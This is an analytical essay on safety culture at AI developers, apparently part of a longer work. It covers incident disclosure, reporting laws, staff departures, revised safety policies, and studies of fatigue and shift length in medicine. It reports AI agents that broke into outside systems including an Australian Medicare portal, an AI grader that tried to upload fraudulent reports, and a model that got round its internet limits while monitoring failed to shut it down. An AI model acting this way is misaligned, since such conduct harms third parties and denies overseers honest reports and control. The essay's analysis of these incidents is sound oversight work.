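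On September 16, OpenAI published six more cases and a voluntary procedure for reporting others. Fried and Sabin report that any employee may flag a suspected case for review by the safety and alignment teams. OpenAI aims to publish a case within 6 business days if it needs no further investigation, and within 12 if it needs a minor one. Complex cases, which usually involve third parties, take longer and have no fixed deadline. Employees who think a case should be public but are overruled can take it to senior leaders.

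OpenAI had published 19 cases by October 16, most of them from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). The four newest all happened in June, but OpenAI did not know about three of them until August or September. Forlini dates the earliest of the 19 to January, while Fried and Sabin describe one from October 2025.

Edmondson's study is a reason not to rank companies by these numbers. OpenAI has published 19 cases partly because it searched its old records for them. A competitor that has published none may have better-behaved models, or it may not have looked. Similarly, the higher number of cases in May and June could be a real increase, or it could reflect which training runs the investigators searched most thoroughly.

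The delay in finding cases also makes recent months look safer than they were. If a company needs three months to find half of its incidents, its count for the latest quarter will probably be missing at least half. The most recent of the 19 cases was on October 6, ten days before Forlini's article, but few of the others happened after June. The problem may have faded, because OpenAI has since cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation. But the same tally taken in July would also have shown very little for June.

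In the October 6 incident, an AI model that OpenAI used to grade other models' work tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings, a problem hospitals have never had. In one of the June cases, an AI grader had failed to flag consistently that the agent it was grading had broken into a government website. Companies that use AI to monitor AI will need some way to check the monitor's reports, and exhausted or overloaded staff are likely to rely on the monitor most.

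### From a breach to the prime minister's office in 92 days

An OpenAI agent researching medical spending also broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent was not believed to have accessed personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

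| Stage | Dates (Australian time) | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI had recorded it internally | June 19 to August 12 | 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's notice to Australia | August 12 to September 10 | 29 |
| From the notice to the prime minister's office | September 10 to 19 | 9 |

The first stage may have been slightly shorter than 54 days, because OpenAI's security team had documented the breach "by" August 12, after a review of billions of agent runs. The delay was a failure of detection rather than of speaking up, since apparently nobody knew about the breach.

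The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI had a record of the incident and did not tell the agency whose system its agent had entered. In the Hugging Face case, it had told the victim on the same day it made the connection. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack, so OpenAI's silence would not have kept it private. The Medicare breach was also one of many cases the review found, and the team may have been working through a queue. The tabled documents do not show which explanation is right.

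When OpenAI did send an email, it went at 2:42 a.m. to an address where members of the public can report security problems. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare's payments, found it almost 36 hours later in a daily check of that inbox. The agency's staff confirmed the vulnerability after the weekend, on September 15. Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). That is fair, although about a tenth of the 92 days passed while his own government had the report.

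Wider monitoring would shorten the first stage, a firm deadline would shorten the second, and a named contact who answers the phone would shorten the third. Nothing in the documents suggests that tiredness caused the delay, though more rest for everyone involved might have helped at any stage.

### The three dismissed researchers

A reporting procedure open to all employees depends on their willingness to use it. In the fall of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026, Associated Press) reports very different accounts from the company and the researchers.

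OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information," which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." It did not describe the violations in more detail.

The researchers deny misconduct. Korbak said OpenAI attributed his dismissal to how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. According to the three researchers' open letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

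Outsiders cannot tell who is right because neither side has published the messages in question. A company may have a legitimate reason to dismiss someone who shares secrets, even with a safety organization and for a good purpose. It may also use a confidentiality rule to remove people whose warnings are inconvenient, and the two cases would look alike from outside.

They might also look alike from inside the company. The researchers wrote in their letter that communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak," according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). An engineer who cannot see the evidence does not know which message to METR broke the rules, so the safest response is to send fewer. This could happen even if every dismissal was justified. The letter is the only evidence so far that it has happened, and its writers have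 an obvious interest in the matter and no longer work at the company.

OpenAI could use the pharmacist's method to find out whether employees speak up less after the dismissals. Forlini reports that the company's automatic monitoring now covers all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations. Suppose the monitoring finds 40 incidents in a quarter, 20 of which employees had independently flagged. If that share drops from 50% to 25% after the dismissals, employees are speaking up less, whatever has happened to the total number of incidents. A fair comparison would use incidents of similar difficulty, and employees may also flag less once they know about the automatic monitoring. Fatigue could produce the same drop, so the company would need to ask people why they had not spoken up, in a survey they trusted to be anonymous.

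### What the law requires

Until recently, AI developers in the United States had no specific legal duty to report incidents like these. Chen told Axios that OpenAI's procedure was voluntary because the industry had no common framework with explicit disclosure standards. California and New York now have laws that set reporting deadlines.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
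| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Deadline for a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |

Both deadlines run from when the company knows of the incident. Neither law governs notice to a foreign government, but the Medicare dates illustrate the effect of similar deadlines. If OpenAI had owed Australia a report within 15 days of August 12, the notice would have arrived by August 27, or by August 15 under a 72-hour deadline. Neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days before August 12.

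A deadline that starts with discovery also means that a company creates reporting duties for itself when it searches its old records, while a company that never looks, or whose employees keep quiet, has nothing to report.

The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. Most of California's incident categories require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. An exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Nobody has reported an injury from the Hugging Face or Medicare break-ins, so it is doubtful that either would count. Near misses, which make up much of what a good hospital ward reports, mostly fall outside the definition. They are left to voluntary procedures like OpenAI's, which may or may not make anyone safer.

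California also protects some employees of AI developers who raise concerns about catastrophic risk. The protection covers disclosures to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to act. It does not cover disclosures to private evaluators such as METR, so an employee who takes a concern to one has weaker legal protection, even if the company invited the evaluator in.

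There are no official incident figures yet. New York's reporting duty has not begun, and California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, does not have to publish its first anonymized summary until January 2027. The summary will combine the companies' reports, so readers will not be able to compare developers. A rise in the total from one year to the next could mean more incidents, better monitoring or employees more willing to speak up. It will be hard to tell which unless the state also finds out how much of their agents' activity the companies monitor.

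## Safety culture at AI developers: fatigue, competition or learning

Even complete incident figures would not show why a developer's checks had weakened. Its staff might be exhausted, or the company might be racing a rival. It might also have learned that a check never found anything and dropped it, in which case its safety culture has not eroded. In all three cases, an outside observer would see only that staff had stopped doing a check.

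### Four teams

Imagine four teams that test AI models before release, with the same skills, tools and number of tests to run. Two are exhausted after a year of new software and reorganizations, and two are rested. One exhausted team and one rested team work for companies whose closest rival is about to launch a model. The other two teams work for companies with no close rival. Suppose that a team normally skips 4% of its required checks, and that whatever causes teams to skip more raises this to 12%.

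| Team | Checks skipped if only exhaustion matters | Checks skipped if only the race matters |
|---|---|---|
| Rested, no race | 4% | 4% |
| Exhausted, no race | 12% | 4% |
| Rested, in a race | 4% | 12% |
| Exhausted, in a race | 12% | 12% |

A researcher who compared only the rested team outside a race with the exhausted team in one would find 4% and 12% under either explanation, so the comparison would not identify the cause. Those are probably the easiest teams to find, since companies in a race tend to work people hard. An exhausted team outside a race, or a rested team in one, would be much more informative, but the AI industry probably has few of either.

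Competition could also erode safety practice by exhausting people. The rested team in a race would then skip only 4%, and the results would match the exhaustion column even though the race was the root cause. Such a company could keep racing if it hired enough people to keep everyone rested.

Learning would leave a different pattern. For example, if an analysis found that every model had passed a certain test for two years, all four teams might drop the test in the same month, and the number of serious faults reaching customers would not rise.

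Fatigue and competition should also produce different kinds of cuts to safety work. Tired people mostly leave tasks undone without deciding to, such as checking a log. Under competitive pressure, managers cut work deliberately, for example by signing off on one week of testing instead of four. Outsiders can see a developer's launch dates, budgets and published policies far more easily than its unread logs, so public evidence is likely to make competition look more important than fatigue, whichever matters more.

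### What Robinson blamed

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI's safety team and explained why in an essay in *The Atlantic* on October 3, 2026. In his three and a half years at the company, he helped draft its preparedness framework (its policy on severe risks) and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking the care he thinks is needed.

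In Robinson's account, sprinting left his former colleagues less time to think, and he did not blame tiredness. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called them smart and hard-working people who try to make good choices. They were so busy that they rarely had a chance to consider major changes, according to the Chinese summary of his essay in 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*. Rested staff on the same launch schedule would have had the same problem, much like the patent examiners whose hours per application fell with each promotion.

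Robinson also blamed a lack of knowledge. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with hands-on experience of keeping aircraft safe, running a nuclear reactor or managing risk in the financial system. If OpenAI had few such people, it would lack what Cohen and Levinthal call the prior knowledge needed to absorb what those industries have learned. His observation is suggestive at best, because one person cannot meet everyone at a company of that size, but he oversaw 12 safety reports and ought to have met most of the people who worked on them.

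Robinson's main target was "iterative deployment," OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems emerge. OpenAI could fairly call this learning, but Robinson objected that it guarantees periodic failures, and that the failures get bigger as models become more capable. As an invented example, if each round of fixes cuts the chance of a serious failure by 20% while the harm from such a failure doubles with each release, expected harm grows by a factor of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 per release. After five releases it is about ten times as high, even though the company has learned something every time. This conclusion depends on harm growing faster than safeguards improve. If each round of fixes cut the chance of failure by 60%, expected harm would fall.

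One of his examples dates from after the Hugging Face break-in, when OpenAI had already tightened its security. A model in training got around the limits on its internet access. According to the Chinese technology site ifanr, the monitoring system alerted staff but did not shut the model down as designed. 华尔街见闻 reports that someone stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after the alarm. The failed shutdown was a design fault, which rest would not have prevented. The delay is harder to interpret, because it could have come from tired staff, too many alerts or unclear authority to stop a run.

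OpenAI answered that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down." Constantin notes that in the same week, OpenAI shelved the launch of its Astra model after it failed the company's own safety tests. This supports OpenAI's answer and suggests that the company does not always put the race first. But one cancelled launch is also compatible with Robinson's complaint, because a company can stop a model that fails its safety tests and still give people too little time to design good tests.

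### Earlier departures

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling highly capable AI, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products," and described a long disagreement with OpenAI's leadership over the company's core priorities, according to Fortune (2024). Leike blames priorities even more directly than Robinson does.

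OpenAI had publicly pledged 20% of its computing resources to superalignment, but Leike also said the team had been "struggling for compute," according to Lawfare. A shortage of computing power is not fatigue, and a week's holiday would not have relieved it. The shortage would fit production pressure if the computing power went to products instead, as Leike's remark about shiny products implies. Outsiders cannot check this because OpenAI has not published how much computing power the team received.

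OpenAI dissolved the team almost as soon as Leike and its other leader, Ilya Sutskever, had left. Lawfare concluded that OpenAI was no longer taking catastrophic risk seriously, but that goes further than the evidence, since a company can move safety work into other teams. Reorganization can still remove checks, as it did at the Ministry of Defence before the Nimrod crash, and OpenAI has repeatedly reorganized its safety work. When Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left in 2026, Gizmodo remarked on the high turnover among the company's safety leaders. Each new leader has to relearn which warnings the last one took seriously, so change can harm safety work even if nobody is exhausted.

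Staff at Anthropic have raised complaints too. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research, resigned in February 2026 and wrote in a letter that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions," according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. Tech Brew (2026) reports that Sharma also described constant "pressures to set aside what matters most." He did not specify a check that Anthropic had skipped, so the letter is weak evidence about safety practice. In the same week, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plan to put advertising in ChatGPT, and worried that the revenue would give the company an incentive to break its promises about the ads. Both described pressure on judgment rather than exhaustion.

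The account closest to change fatigue comes from Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who helped build OpenAI's coding agent Codex and liked the job. After leaving, he wrote that "everything breaks when you scale that quickly" and that there was no personal drama behind his departure, according to Tangermann, in *OpenAI Engineer Quits, Says Company Is Pure Chaos Inside*. He describes a heavy load of change, and his account is more believable because he had no grievance. But it concerns the strain of growth on the company in general and does not establish that any safety check suffered.

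### Who leaves and who speaks

Satisfied employees rarely resign in public, so the number of public resignations is a poor guide to employees' opinions. Suppose two laboratories each have 400 safety staff. At the first, 40 think safety is failing, and one in eight of them resigns publicly. At the second, 200 think so, but only one in 40 of them resigns publicly, because the others fear losing their shares or being sued. Both laboratories would have five public resignations, even though five times as many people at the second are worried.

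Fear of legal trouble is real. In 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published a letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. Platformer also noted that they offered few details, which could mean that the agreements constrained them or that they had few details to give. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in the fall of 2026 may have made current staff even more cautious.

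ifanr describes a largely hostile reaction to Robinson's essay on the forum Hacker News. Some commenters accused people like him of finding a conscience once they were rich, and others wanted anyone who resigns on principle to disclose their shares in the company. Defenders replied that people without money cannot afford to speak. The defenders have the better argument, because wealth explains when Robinson could speak but not whether he was right. Disclosure would still help readers judge a critic's incentives. If Robinson kept his shares, criticizing the company put some of their value at risk. Staff who leave for a competitor, as Leike did when he joined Anthropic within weeks, have an incentive to criticize their old employer.

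Relying on accounts from people who left weakens the claim that safety culture is bad more than it weakens explanations of what is making it bad. If exhaustion were the main cause, exhausted people should be common among those who leave, since Cox and colleagues found that change fatigue goes with a stronger intention to quit. Yet Robinson and Leike both blamed priorities and methods. This is some evidence against fatigue, but it is limited because exhaustion makes a less impressive public statement than a warning about the company's priorities, and exhausted people may leave quietly. Robinson was still advertising for a safety transparency editor on September 10, less than a month before the essay appeared, according to 华尔街见闻. That looks more like sudden disillusionment than a slow slide into passivity, but people often go on recruiting until the week they resign.

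### Rewritten safety policies

A safety policy is in one respect better evidence than a resignation letter, because the company publishes it whether or not anyone is unhappy. Companies revise these policies deliberately, so fatigue is unlikely to cause a revision directly. The more useful comparison is between learning and competition. Barkett and colleagues proposed distinguishing them by asking whether a change followed new safety information or a competitor's move.

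In April 2025, OpenAI updated its *Preparedness Framework*. The new version allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce any adjustment publicly, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

A rival's actions trigger this clause, so it fits competition better than learning. OpenAI did not cite a particular rival's launch as its reason for adding the clause. Anthropic had included a similar provision in a footnote to its policy in October 2024, so OpenAI may have been following Anthropic's wording. There is no public record of OpenAI using the clause.

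The clause has a reasonable argument behind it. If 90 of 100 would-be attackers can already get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI's safeguards can stop only the other ten. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them. Suppose a company has four rivals, and each has an independent 10% chance in any year of releasing a dangerous model with weak safeguards. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, so a provision meant for emergencies would be available roughly one year in three.

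Anthropic's rewrite went further. Earlier versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to pausing training if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3, published in February 2026, replaced this with a weaker commitment and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic also promised to publish regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals.

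Some of Anthropic's reasons for the revision count as learning. It had found that tests for dangerous abilities often gave unclear results, so a threshold that looked precise on paper was hard to apply to a real model. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also told *Time* that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors pressed ahead. The revision loosened the company's commitment to stop, at least partly because of competition, and tightened its commitment to publish.

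By contrast, after its agents had broken into outside systems, OpenAI said in the fall of 2026 that it was tightening security in research and testing, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models, according to Constantin. These changes followed new safety information and made the rules stricter, so they pass the test for learning. Robinson's complaint still applies, since the information came from a failure.

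Three revisions at two companies are too few for statistical analysis, and they are the best-known ones rather than a random sample. They suggest that competition leads companies to weaken their commitments not to do certain things, while incidents lead them to tighten technical controls. If so, a developer can become less willing to stop even as its monitoring improves.

### Evidence of restraint

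Critics of the industry usually understate the opposing evidence. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that, within a few weeks, OpenAI cancelled its latest model over safety problems found in testing, stopped training its most advanced models and notified more than 100 institutions about rogue agents. OpenAI also published the 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents. Each step cost money or embarrassed the company, and a company indifferent to safety would have avoided them. However, outside researchers had found the German wiki episode before OpenAI disclosed it, so some of the openness was not entirely voluntary.

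On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 people working at AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatures add to the evidence from people who resigned, and they suggest that many insiders still feel able to raise a problem. But the letter was not a survey, and nobody knows what the employees who didn't sign think. If the companies had 20,000 employees in total, only about 5.5% would have signed. The letter was also about how fast AI systems improve, so it is not evidence that the signers were tired.

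In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for the industry to slow down, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the plan. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. He opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture," meaning rules that established companies shape to keep out smaller ones.

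Even if the executives are sincere, their appeals support the competition explanation. They have the most power to slow their own companies, yet they want governments to make everyone slow down together. Their reluctance to go first is understandable, because at the rate of progress METR measured, if a laboratory stopped alone for three months, its rivals' models would handle tasks about 1.8 times as long by the time it resumed. The laboratory might close much of that gap quickly, since it would still know how to train models, but customers could have left in the meantime.

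Robinson likewise argued that pressure for safety has to come from outside the companies, according to 华尔街见闻. He and the executives agree on more than their public quarrel suggests, but they differ over how much a company could do by itself. Robinson is more convincing on this point, because hiring people from aviation, or giving staff time to consider a major change, would not require a rival's consent.

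### The missing survey

There appears to be no published survey of change fatigue or safety climate (what employees report about their organization's safety culture) among staff at any AI developer. The Baker Panel asked workers at BP's refineries whether the culture encouraged them to raise safety concerns, and the share of operators who disagreed ranged from 1% to 30%. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the equivalent figure at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind is closer to 1% or to 30%, though the companies may have asked their staff privately.

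A developer could approximate the four-team experiment without much difficulty by giving its testers the six-statement change fatigue scale every month, logging skipped checks and recording when rivals launched models. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between skip rates of 4% and 12%, it would need about 180 checks from each of the two kinds of team. A large laboratory could collect that many quickly, but in practice it would need several teams of each kind because colleagues share habits and managers. It would also have to record which checks it had dropped on purpose, to avoid mistaking learning for neglect.

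Without such data, fatigue remains a possible cause that nobody has measured at the organizations where people worry about it most. Production pressure has better support, from departing staff, published policies and chief executives. But a fatigue effect of the size that Zhang and colleagues estimated among nurses would not show up in any of these sources, and could still add to the harm from competition.

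### Has safety practice declined systematically?

The fifth claim is that safety practice keeps getting worse across an organization. Some of the record at AI developers fits this claim. OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team in 2024 and, according to the *Financial Times*, had cut testing from months to days by 2025. It then allowed itself to follow a rival's lower standard, and in 2026 Anthropic weakened its promise to pause. These changes all go in the same direction over about two years, a more consistent pattern than one would expect from scattered lapses.

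Other evidence does not fit the idea that safety practice has eroded. OpenAI has expanded its automated monitoring, and in 2026 it withheld a model that it had been about to launch. Anthropic publishes more about its risks than before. Models also need more testing each year, so a company could do more safety work than in 2023 and still be further from doing enough. The main argument of Robinson's essay is that OpenAI's care has not kept up with its models, which could be true even if the company has never lowered a standard.

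The claim is therefore plausible for particular commitments, especially promises to stop, but unproven for safety practice as a whole. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which has had the most departures and disclosed the most incidents, so it may not generalize well to Google DeepMind or xAI. Where decline is visible, competition explains it better than fatigue.

The stricter controls of late 2026 are too recent to judge. A year without incidents could make them seem unnecessary, particularly if a rival has just launched something better. A run of safe flights had the same effect on NASA's reforms after Challenger.

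## Interventions on pace and workload

American hospitals can schedule trainee doctors for shifts of 24 hours or more, and researchers have randomly assigned some of these doctors to shorter shifts. These trials are the most careful tests of whether reducing tiredness makes dangerous work safer, though they concern lack of sleep rather than change fatigue.

### Shorter shifts for doctors

*Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors* (Landrigan, Rothschild et al., 2004) compared two schedules for interns (first-year doctors in training) in two intensive care units at a Boston hospital. On the traditional schedule, interns worked a shift of 24 hours or more every third night and were scheduled for 77 to 81 hours a week. The new schedule reduced the longest shift to about 16 hours and the week to 60 to 63 hours. Observers followed the interns day and night for 5,888 hours,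 and two doctors who did not know which schedule applied rated each suspected error.

Interns made 136.0 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the traditional schedule and 100.1 on the new one, a drop of 26%. Serious diagnostic errors fell from 18.6 to 3.3. These counts include errors caught in time. The rate of preventable injuries did not differ significantly, but this is weak evidence either way because the study had only an 11% chance of detecting a 25% difference in injuries involving interns.

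With the shorter shifts, four interns shared the work that three had done before, so each unit had about 246 scheduled intern hours a week (4 × 61.5), compared with 237 (3 × 79). The new schedule also gave the outgoing and incoming interns an hour's overlap in the evening to hand over patients.

Two much larger trials tested the 16-hour shift limit that the accreditor of American training programs set for first-year doctors in 2011 and dropped in 2017. In the FIRST trial, published in 2016, Bilimoria and colleagues randomly assigned 117 surgical programs to keep the limit or schedule longer shifts, with a maximum of 80 hours a week in both groups, as NEJM Journal Watch notes. In the programs that kept the limit, 9.0% of patients died or had a serious complication, compared with 9.1% in the other programs.

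The iCOMPARE trial did the same with 63 internal medicine programs. Where programs could schedule longer shifts, the share of patients who died within 30 days fell from 12.6% the year before the trial to 12.5% in the trial year, according to HealthDay (2019). Under the limit, it fell from 12.7% to 12.2%. The improvement was 0.4 percentage points smaller with longer shifts. The researchers had decided in advance that a gap of less than one point would count as no worse, and the upper confidence limit, 0.93 points, fell just below that margin. The trial could therefore have missed several extra deaths per thousand patients.

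Charles Czeisler, a sleep researcher who worked on the 2004 study, objected that both iCOMPARE groups were exhausted. He told Emery of *Physician's Weekly* that three out of four of the doctors were exempt from important limits, so "you don't have a non-fatigued group here." The objection is sound, so iCOMPARE is evidence about one rule for first-year doctors rather than about rest.

### More sleep and more errors

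Landrigan and Czeisler had meanwhile run a larger trial, ROSTERS, expecting shorter shifts to reduce errors again. *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues, 2020) reports the trial, which studied trainee doctors in six American children's intensive care units. Each unit spent eight months on a schedule with shifts of 24 hours or more and eight months on one with shifts of 16 hours or less, in random order. Doctors had four months to settle in before each period, so unfamiliarity with the new hours probably doesn't explain the results.

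| | With 24-hour shifts | Without 24-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work per week | 68.4 | 61.9 |
| Hours of sleep per week | 49.1 | 52.9 |
| Days with under four hours of sleep | 25% | 9% |
| Patients per trainee doctor | 6.7 | 8.8 |
| Serious errors by trainees, per 1,000 patient-days | 79.0 | 97.1 |
| Serious errors by anyone on the unit, per 1,000 patient-days | 131.5 | 181.3 |

On the shorter shifts, the trainees slept more and did better on tests of alertness, but their rate of serious errors was 53% higher after adjustment for hospital and period.

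The most likely explanation is that each doctor had more patients, 8.8 instead of 6.7. Cutting the week from 68.4 to 61.9 hours would have raised the load only to about 7.4 if the number of doctors and patients had stayed the same. The rest of the increase presumably came from how hospitals filled the new rosters, since each made its own staffing plan and none had to add doctors.

The results varied widely between hospitals. Errors rose at three units, fell by about three-quarters at one and did not change clearly at the other two. The three units where errors rose had the most patients per doctor at the start, and the one where errors fell had the fewest. If workload had no effect, the chance of this exact pattern would be 1 in 60. But the researchers considered workload only after seeing the results and considering other explanations, so 1 in 60 overstates the evidence.

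The researchers also adjusted the results for workload. One version of the calculation gave 46% fewer errors on the shorter shifts, a second gave 26% fewer, and a third gave 32% more. Only the first supports Czeisler's statement, in Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts*, that the new schedule was associated with a 50% reduction after adjusting for workload. The trial paper calls the workload finding exploratory.

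Other staff made roughly 60% more errors without the long shifts, which is harder to explain because the trial was not about their shifts. Subtracting the trainees' errors from the unit totals leaves about 84 errors per 1,000 patient-days without the long shifts and 52 with them. Overstretched trainees may have passed work on to nurses. The data collectors also knew which schedule was in force, though the doctors who classified the errors did not.

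Reviews of the wider research are inconclusive. *The effects of resident work hours on well‐being, performance, and education* finds too little evidence that limiting hours makes care safer, though it also cites a British study in which doctors on a 48-hour week made fewer errors than those on 56 hours. *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency* covers 14 studies of the doctors' own safety, with mixed results for sleepiness and fatigue. In one study, burnout became more common among doctors with more than eight patients after their shifts became shorter.

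The two Landrigan trials are consistent if rest helps only when somebody else takes over the work. Suppose 12 people review 240 software changes a week, or 20 each, and their manager gives everyone one week off in four. Nine people are then at work each week, reviewing almost 27 changes each. That is 33% more, about the same as the increase in patients per doctor in ROSTERS. To keep the load at 20, the company would need 16 reviewers or would have to cut the number of changes to 180 a week. Otherwise, the reviewers may miss more faults even though they are better rested.

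### Risk assessments for reorganizations

Under management of change, a rule from the chemical and nuclear industries, nobody may make a significant change until someone has assessed its risks. The rule first applied to equipment. Since 1992, American law has required hazardous plants to do such a review for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures. After the Texas City explosion, the Chemical Safety Board urged the regulator to extend the requirement explicitly to mergers, job cuts and budget cuts.

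The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, published guidance in 2003 that applies the same idea to reorganizations at sites with major chemical hazards. The regulator asks companies to assess the risks of the transition as well as those of the new organization once it is running. For example, a plant that merges two maintenance teams might be safe with the merged team but dangerous in the month when half its members are learning the other half's equipment.

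INSAG-18, a report that an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency published in the same year, gives similar advice to nuclear operators. It recommends giving changes more scrutiny the more they matter to safety, and considering the combined effect of changes that look minor individually. The second recommendation addresses change load, because a manager who assesses five small changes separately could approve each one without noticing that the same eight people have to absorb all of them.

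The rule would have been useful at the Ministry of Defence. A list of every safety task the RAF's chief engineer performed, with the name of the person who would take over each one, would have shown that nobody was taking over the airworthiness meetings. Such a list takes a few hours to write and doesn't require measuring fatigue.

There appears to be no controlled evidence that management of change prevents accidents. The support comes mainly from inquiries into disasters at companies that reorganized without assessing the risks, and inquiries leave out similar reorganizations that ended safely. A direct test would also be almost impossible. If one major accident occurs per 1,000 sites per year and management of change halves that rate, researchers would need about 47,000 site-years with it and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 1,000 sites in each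 group, that would take 47 years. Counting overdue inspections or skipped checks before and after each reorganization would give an answer much sooner.

Requiring an assessment for each organizational change can also add to the workload it is meant to limit. BP's refineries already had too many plans and analyses to write, and another form for every staffing change might have made that worse. An assessment is worth the paperwork only if it sometimes leads a manager to postpone or alter a change. If a company's reviewers have approved 200 out of 200 reorganizations without conditions, it should probably abolish the form or give the reviewers more authority.

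### Calendars, project limits, participation and training

A change calendar shows every planned change that will affect a team, so managers can see when three fall in the same month. A limit on simultaneous projects goes further by delaying any project that would exceed it.

Staggering the introduction of new systems can cause surprisingly little delay. Suppose a hospital ward has three systems to learn, and each would take four weeks of the staff's spare attention. If staff start all three together, they finish learning them after 12 weeks. If they take them one at a time, they finish after 4, 8 and 12 weeks. The last system is ready no later, the other two are ready sooner, and staff never have more than one half-learned system. This assumes that the systems don't depend on each other and that attention divides without loss. Switching between systems surely wastes some time, which makes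 starting them together even worse.

Each system has a sponsor who wants to start now, so a rollout calendar helps only if someone has the authority to make sponsors wait. A company adopting AI may lack that authority over its vendor. A bank, for example, could still negotiate a contract that lets it keep the old model for six months after a new one comes out.

Staff would probably welcome a pause between changes. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 21,588 nurses in Hubei using a change fatigue scale with six statements. The nurses agreed most with wanting a period of stability before the next change, which they rated 4.71 out of 7, compared with 3.54 for being tired of all the changes. It is unclear how long this period should last. In the Norwegian study of 66 organizations, many effects of a single change had faded after more than two years, which suggests that a freeze of a few weeks would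 do little for people already worn out.

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the current situation and influencing factors of nurse change fatigue*, recommend resilience training and a "change diary," a weekly timeline for counting and coordinating changes, but they tested neither. They surveyed 451 nurses whose hospital had moved to a new site. Nurses who had prepared for the change averaged 17.68 on the fatigue scale, compared with 20.6 for the others. Preparation may well help, but the prepared nurses may also have been more senior and better paid, and senior and better-paid nurses reported less fatigue in this survey. The paper is also careless, with the placeholder "X%" left in its methods section where the share of estimated answers should be.

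The same survey suggests that reducing night shifts would do little to lower change fatigue. Nurses who worked no nights had an average change fatigue score of 16.04, compared with 19.78 for those who worked one to three a month and 20.02 for those who worked ten or more. Almost all of the difference is between nurses who work some nights and those who work none, and the latter probably have different jobs.

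Participation has better evidence, though it is old. In the 1940s, Coch and French studied a Virginia pajama factory that kept changing how its employees did their jobs. When managers simply announced a change to one group, its output fell and barely recovered, and 17% of the workers quit within 40 days. Two other groups helped design their new jobs, and they soon exceeded their old output without losing anyone. The groups had only 7 to 18 workers each, and the researchers did not assign people at random. They measured output and resignations, not safety, so we don't know whether participation keeps safety checks intact.

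Zhang and colleagues found that nurses in Hubei who reshaped their own tasks and working relationships reported less change fatigue. But this could be because exhausted nurses have no energy left to reshape their work.

Resilience training has been tested in more trials than the other measures. In a 2020 Cochrane review, Kunzler and colleagues collected 44 randomized trials of resilience programs for health workers. Participants reported more resilience and less stress than the control groups, but the reviewers had very low certainty in these results. The main outcomes were psychological rather than safety-related.

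| Measure | Test with a control group | Outcomes in that test |
|---|---|---|
| Change calendar or diary | None known | None |
| Limit on simultaneous projects | None known for fatigue or safety | None |
| Staff participation | Small factory experiment, not randomized | Output, resignations |
| Resilience training | 44 randomized trials | Resilience, stress, mood |

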